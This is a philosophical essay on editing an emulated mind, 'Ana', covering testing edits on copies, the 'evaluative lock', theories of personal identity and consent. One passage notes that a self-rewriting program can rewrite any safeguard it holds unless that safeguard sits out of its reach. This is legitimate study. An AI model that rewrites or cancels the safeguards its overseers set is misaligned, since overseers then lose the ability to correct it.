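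*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that making more of a self-modifying system editable can only raise the best performance it could eventually reach, since the system can always restore the newly editable parts. This is right in principle, but the paper allows that the way a system learns may keep it from reaching that performance. If an edit leaves Ana unable to learn, she may never find out that she should reverse it. Perhaps for similar reasons, designers often make the part that does the editing unchangeable. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), most self-improving AI systems have such a part, a "meta agent" that modifies the rest, and the paper proposes making it editable too.

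Koch suggests three ways to reduce the risk: analysing an edit without running it, running it in isolation, and using a model to predict its effects. Analysis is enough for the learning speed, because simple algebra shows that any αβ between 0 and 1 brings the association steadily closer to its target. Most edits to a mind won't be so easy to analyse, but the company could first try them on a copy of Ana, which is as accurate a model of her as anyone could have.

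A test can still miss rare problems. Suppose an edit gives Ana a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a severe breakdown. A copy tested for 30 days would have a 97 per cent chance of getting through without one. Testing 100 copies for 30 days, in varied surroundings, would reduce the chance of missing the problem to about 5 per cent, if the breakdowns are independent. But if emulations are people, it would also deliberately expose 100 people to the risk. Month-long tests, however many are run, would not reveal harm that takes ten years to develop.

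A test also needs a standard for judging whether the edit succeeded, and the edit may change that standard. Suppose Ana values patience and is considering an edit that would stop her counting patience as a reason to keep a change. The result would look like a loss by her present standard, but the edited copy would see nothing wrong with it. In the extreme case, an edit could make her approve of every edit, so her approval afterwards would be no evidence in its favour.

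Koch calls this the "evaluative lock". If Ana uses her old standard to justify the new one, the old standard still governs the change. If she uses a third standard, she needs to say what it is and why it should take priority. Koch allows that standards can change. A standard has to stay fixed only while someone is using it to make a particular judgement, and the next judgement may be about that standard. This limit is logical, because judging means applying some standard, and it affects people as much as emulations. For example, someone deciding whether to have children can't consult the preferences they will develop as a parent.

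Testing on a copy helps here too. The unedited Ana can watch how the copy treats its friends, ask it why patience stopped mattering to it, and judge its answers by her old standard. She might come to prefer the new standard for reasons she already accepts. But if she and the copy keep disagreeing, more testing won't show which of them is right.

Ana could also arrange for the company to restore her old data after a month unless the edited version meets conditions she has written down beforehand. She would have to make sure that her edited self couldn't change this arrangement. Zhang and colleagues show that a program able to rewrite all of itself can also rewrite any safeguard it contains, including the part that enforces the safeguard. An unconditional safeguard has to be stored somewhere the program can't write to. If the edited Ana could cancel the restoration, she would use her new standard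 to decide whether to apply the old one. If she can't, the company alone controls the restoration, and she has to trust the company to use her conditions and not its own.

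## Whether the same person remains after an edit

If the company restores Ana's old data after a month, it may be giving her back her old values, or it may be ending the life of whoever lived through that month. Which of these it is doing depends on what makes someone the same person over time. This question arises only if Ana has a mind, so the discussion from here on assumes that she does.

"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike (qualitative identity) or one and the same person (numerical identity). Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates the difference with a white billiard ball that someone paints red. The ball is qualitatively different but numerically the same. Similarly, friends who say a man is "not the same person" since his accident mean that his character has changed, not that he has died. Losing her fear of dogs would change Ana qualitatively. The harder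 question is whether an edit could make her stop existing and put somebody else in her place.

The size of a change doesn't settle whether the same person remains. Parfit points out that a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are one organism, but an artist who repaints a self-portrait as a portrait of his father has destroyed the first painting, even if the two faces look alike.

### Psychological continuity

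According to psychological theories, people survive as long as their later mental states are linked to their earlier ones in the right way. Gustafsson's *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* sets out Parfit's version. A direct connection holds when, for instance, someone remembers an earlier experience or keeps an earlier desire. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if there are enough direct connections between them. From one day to the next, Parfit requires at least half as many as nearly everyone has. Two stages are psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them. An old general who has forgotten his boyhood can therefore be continuous with the boy, through the young officer he once was, who remembered it.

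Suppose an ordinary person has 1,000 connections from one day to the next, which makes the threshold 500. If an editor replaces 600 of Ana's memories, beliefs and desires in one night, she wakes with 400 connections to the day before, and the chain breaks. If the editor replaces 100 a night for six nights, she wakes each morning with 900, and the chain holds. Both edits replace the same 600 items, so on this theory the speed of an edit can decide whether Ana survives it. This result is strange, and it depends on a threshold that nobody has justified. Gustafsson reports the objection that there is nothing special about one half.

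Chalmers also favours gradual change. He thinks a person could reasonably expect to survive a complete overhaul of their cognitive system if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the last.

### Turning one person into another

Parfit's "combined spectrum" is a range of possible operations. At one end, surgeons change nothing. Further along, they replace more and more of the patient with parts from another person, until nothing of the patient is left at the far end. In the version given in Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), the other person has the body and mind of the film star Greta Garbo.

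An editor could change Ana in a similar way by editing only her data. Suppose the other person is Ben, and his file and Ana's each list 10^15 connections that match one to one. (Real brains wouldn't match so neatly, so the editor would also have to add and remove neurons.) The editor copies Ben's values into Ana's file a million connections at a time, which takes a billion edits. After the first edit, the person is surely still Ana. After the last, every value is Ben's, and the person is either Ben or a copy of him.

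If there were a sharp boundary, one of the billion edits would end Ana's life, though the people before and after it would differ in only a billionth of their connections. Reversing that edit would bring her back. If the editor worked through the list in reverse, changing a different million synapses would probably be fatal, so nothing about the synapses themselves could explain why changing them ended her life.

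Parfit concludes that in the middle of the spectrum the question has no definite answer, and "yes" and "no" are equally appropriate. Someone who believes in souls could say instead that a sharp boundary exists that nobody can detect. Parfit's conclusion is hard to accept about oneself, because it is difficult to imagine going to sleep before an operation when there is no fact about whether one will wake up. But the alternative is to believe that a single edit out of a billion is fatal, which seems worse.

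The middle of the series might not contain a working mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation, Emma, whose makers set many of her starting values by averaging thousands of brains. In their example, her early processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. An even mixture of Ana and Ben might be no more coherent. If so, there would be good reason to say that Ana had gone before Ben arrived. But coherence also fades gradually, so this still wouldn't identify a single edit that ended Ana's existence.

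### Bodies, machines and patterns

Under Parfit's Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist only if enough of their brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. Ana would therefore never have been the woman whose brain the engineers scanned. The criterion doesn't directly apply to edits, because Ana has no living brain. Its nearest equivalent would identify her with the computer that runs her. She would then survive all billion edits and end up with Ben's memories, but moving her unedited data to a new computer would kill her.

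The roboticist Hans Moravec held nearly the opposite view. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) quotes him: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." On this view, Ana can change computers safely, but edits put her survival at risk. Moravec added that only some of a person's pattern lasts a lifetime, so he could allow many edits, but he would still need to say how much of the pattern has to remain.

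Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent of 931 philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. When asked about a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards saying the person survives and 31 per cent towards saying the person dies.

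Chalmers leans towards psychological views but isn't sure. He argues that a person could survive a gradual upload. If surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month, no single replacement seems to end his life, so he should still exist after 100 months. The same reasoning would prove that Ana still exists at the end of the series from Ana to Ben, when every number is Ben's, so small steps can't be enough by themselves. Dave's case is stronger because each silicon part does the old part's job, which leaves his memories and character intact at the end, whereas none of Ana's are left.

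Chalmers also thinks that an unbroken stream of consciousness is an extremely strong reason to believe that a person continues. But if an editor worked slowly while Ana was awake, her stream might never break. Anyone who relies on the stream alone has to accept that she could survive as someone with Ben's memories. That is less absurd than it sounds, because a woman of eighty may share few memories or opinions with the child she was at five.

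### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thought people are wrong to worry about whether they will remain the same person. Gustafsson describes the issue as which relation to a future person justifies people's special concern for their own future. Identity seems a poor candidate because it is all or nothing, whereas it seems reasonable for the patient's concern to fade gradually along the spectrum. Identity also seems a poor candidate if surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a new body, because the original person can't be identical to both resulting people but seems to have reason for concern about each.

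Parfit argues that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter, so someone whom a machine destroys and replicates fares about as well as someone who survives normally. On this view, Ana would not need to find out whether the edited person would be her. She could ask how much of her memory, character and plans would continue, a question that can be answered even for cases in the middle of the spectrum.

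Gustafsson objects that purely psychological continuity can't be what matters either. One of his examples, taken from Parfit, closely resembles a restored backup. People who take a certain sleeping pill stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half-hour. If the chain of memories has to run forwards in time, it doesn't connect the person awake in that half-hour to the one who gets up the next morning. Learning that the pill causes amnesia should then be as bad as learning that it is a deadly poison, which is plainly wrong. If the chain can run backwards and then forwards, it connects them, but it also connects the two people who result from a split brain. Each would then have reason to care about the other's future as if it were their own. Gustafsson concludes that what matters must include the continuity of a brain.

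Restoring Ana's backup is more drastic than the pill. The sleeper's brain keeps running through the night and may keep a mood or habit from the forgotten half-hour, whereas the restored Ana comes entirely from the old file, so nothing from the past month affects her. If survival requires a forward chain of psychological connections, the woman who lived that month does not survive the restoration. She survives but loses everything the month changed in her if the continuity of the machine can stand in for the continuity of a brain.

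### Three ways to make the same edit

Suppose the company wants to weaken the synapses behind Ana's fear of dogs. It can change them while she is running. It can pause her, make the change and resume. Or it can copy her file, edit the copy and delete the original. All three procedures could leave identical stored connections, but the theories differ on whether Ana survives.

| View | Edit her while she runs | Pause, edit and resume | Edit a copy, delete the original |
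|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, whatever its cause | Survives | Survives | Survives if the original stops before the copy starts |
| Same machine | Survives | Survives | Survives only if the copy runs on the same machine |
| Unbroken stream of consciousness | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Continuity caused mostly from within | Survives a small edit | Probably survives a small edit | Dies |
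| Parfit on what matters | As good as survival | As good as survival | As good as survival |

Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that any complete stop in brain activity is fatal. On his view, an exact copy of a brain would have its own consciousness. If surgeons stopped the original brain and installed the copy in its place, starting the copy would not bring back the original consciousness. But no measurement could distinguish the stopped original from the copy, so Solé concludes that restarting the original would also produce someone new. He accepts that this applies to patients who recover from extreme cold after their brain activity has stopped.

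The argument undermines itself by starting with two brains that have different consciousnesses even though no measurement can tell them apart. If that is possible, the lack of a measurable difference can't show that restarting either brain would have the same result, because their different histories might matter. Parfit's example of a gold watch that spends a month in pieces at the repairer's also suggests that a thing can survive a long interruption.

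Solé's view is especially awkward for an emulation, because the emulated brain has no states between one step of the simulator and the next. If the company stopped the simulator for a year between two steps and then continued with the same inputs, Ana's next state would be the same as it would have been without the pause. A supporter could answer that the processor stays active between ordinary steps but not during a pause. Ana's survival would then depend on processor activity that makes no difference to her thoughts.

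*Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014) takes the view that continuity must come from within. It treats the self as something that keeps itself going, and rejects scanning and copying because too much of the cause of the new mind lies outside the old one. For edits, this view favours changing a few synapses in a mind whose earlier states still produce most of its later ones. It would rule out a very large edit even if the mind never stopped running. It is the only view in the table that gives a clear reason to think Ana's survival might depend on who makes the edit.

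If the original stays paused throughout, the only difference between editing a copy and editing the original in place is where in the computer's memory the final numbers are stored. Anyone who thinks Ana would survive an edit in place, but that the copy would be someone else, has to explain why that location matters. Machine theorists can't explain this if both locations are in the same machine.

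If the original keeps running beside the copy, there are two people, and deleting one ends a separate life. Parfit imagines a scanner that sends a replica of him to Mars but fatally damages his heart. He talks to the replica by video, knowing that he will die in a few days, and the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. On a "closest continuer" theory, which identifies a person with whichever later being is most closely related to them, only the unedited version would be Ana. In Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Cerullo argues that identity can branch, with each copy continuing the original. Even so, if one branch were deleted, somebody would lose whatever she had lived through since the copying, and her whole future. The company should therefore not run both versions unless it is prepared to keep both.

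### Why the edited person's approval is weak evidence

Every theory in the table predicts that the edited Ana will probably say she is still Ana and that nothing terrible happened, so her saying this doesn't favour any of them. Whoever wakes up has Ana's memories and will sincerely remember agreeing to the edit, even if the original died. In Parfit's story, a nervous traveller is reassured because his wife has often used the teleporter and seems fine, but a perfect replica of her would seem fine too.

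Her approval is better evidence about whether the edit was good for her, as long as the edit didn't change her judgement. Suppose the company thinks the edit has a 50 per cent chance of being good for her, and expects her to approve 90 per cent of the time if it is and 30 per cent if it isn't. Her approval then raises the chance to 75 per cent. If the edit changed her preferences so that she would approve 95 per cent of the time in either case, her approval leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

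Changing memories raises a similar problem. An edit could remove Ana's memory of refusing, or of having enjoyed something she no longer wants. Emma's makers alter her until her values feel deeply her own, so her sincerity is partly their product. Bradley and Saad also discuss Sun Probe, Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of a conscious spacecraft that engineers design to want to dive into the Sun. Sun Probe knows it was designed this way and joyfully approves, but its approval does not prove that the engineers treated it well.

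Better evidence would have to come from sources the edit did not alter. Friends could compare the edited Ana with the conditions she wrote down beforehand, which might list what she hoped to keep.

To write that list, Ana would have to decide which features must persist for a changed system to count as the same one, a question Koch raises but leaves open. If only local rules change, such as the strength of one fear, the way she learns and judges can provide the continuity. If that can change too, it can no longer provide continuity. Memories might provide it instead, but the combined spectrum suggests that no exact number of them is essential. Ana's list can record what she cares about keeping without settling at what point she would cease to exist.

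### Consent and control

Under most theories of identity, whether the same person remains after an edit doesn't depend on who makes it, but the morality of the edit depends heavily on this. If Ana weakens her own fear, she is taking a risk with her own life, but the company wrongs her if it does this without asking, even if she is plainly the same person afterwards and enjoys the result.

Anders Sandberg warned in "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014) that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulated person, or copy them without their knowledge (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). He proposed strict privacy protection. He also proposed that the hardware either be legally protected or belong to the emulated person, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He thought encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might also help. If Ana owned her machine,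 the company would need her permission to touch it, much as a surgeon needs a patient's.

Chomanski doubts that laws would be enough, because the people who enforce them can be as selfish or ignorant as the people they police. He suggests letting emulated people pay competing firms to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so that they could leave anyone who treated them badly. But a firm that can edit its customers can also remove their wish to leave. Competition could restrain such firms only if something like Sandberg's tamper-resistant hardware already prevented them from accessing their customers' data.

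Bradley and Saad's story shows what could happen without such protection. Emma is an emulation whose makers want her to be safe and useful enough to sell. When she makes choices they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters, and delete her belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, and they consider the routine deletion of her copies wrongful destruction. They argue that her makers would need to justify this treatment even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that she had interests like a human's.

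Ana's makers could try to edit her until she consented. Bradley and Saad reply that such consent comes too late to authorise the process that produced it. It would also be uninformed, because the makers rely on deceiving her, and it might lapse as they kept changing her. The same problem could affect edits Ana requests. If the company had secretly made her more compliant last year, her request for an edit today would carry less weight, even if she typed it in herself.

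Failed edits raise a different problem, because the person they affect may be unable to consent to anything. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he worries that some might have lives not worth living or be unable to express their wishes, and asks whether to stop them or store them indefinitely. An editor could also try to repair them. A small repair to a confused and suffering version of Ana seems comparable to emergency treatment of a patient who can't speak. Restoring an old backup is harder to justify, since it might end her existence along with her suffering. Pausing her would stop the distress while other people decided what to do, unless Solé is right that a pause is fatal.

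Ana's authority over her own data also has limits. She can accept risks for herself, but if she edited herself so heavily that she became someone else, that new person would have agreed to nothing. Suppose the edited Ana, at the end of her month, asks the company to cancel the restoration. If she is the same person, her latest wish would normally override her earlier instructions, but the edit may have produced that wish. If she is someone new, Ana had no right to agree to that person's deletion. In either case, the instructions Ana signed a month ago don't by themselves justify the restoration. The company should decide how it would handle such a request before it makes the edit, and Ana has good reason not to make an edit that she could undo only by deleting an unwilling person.
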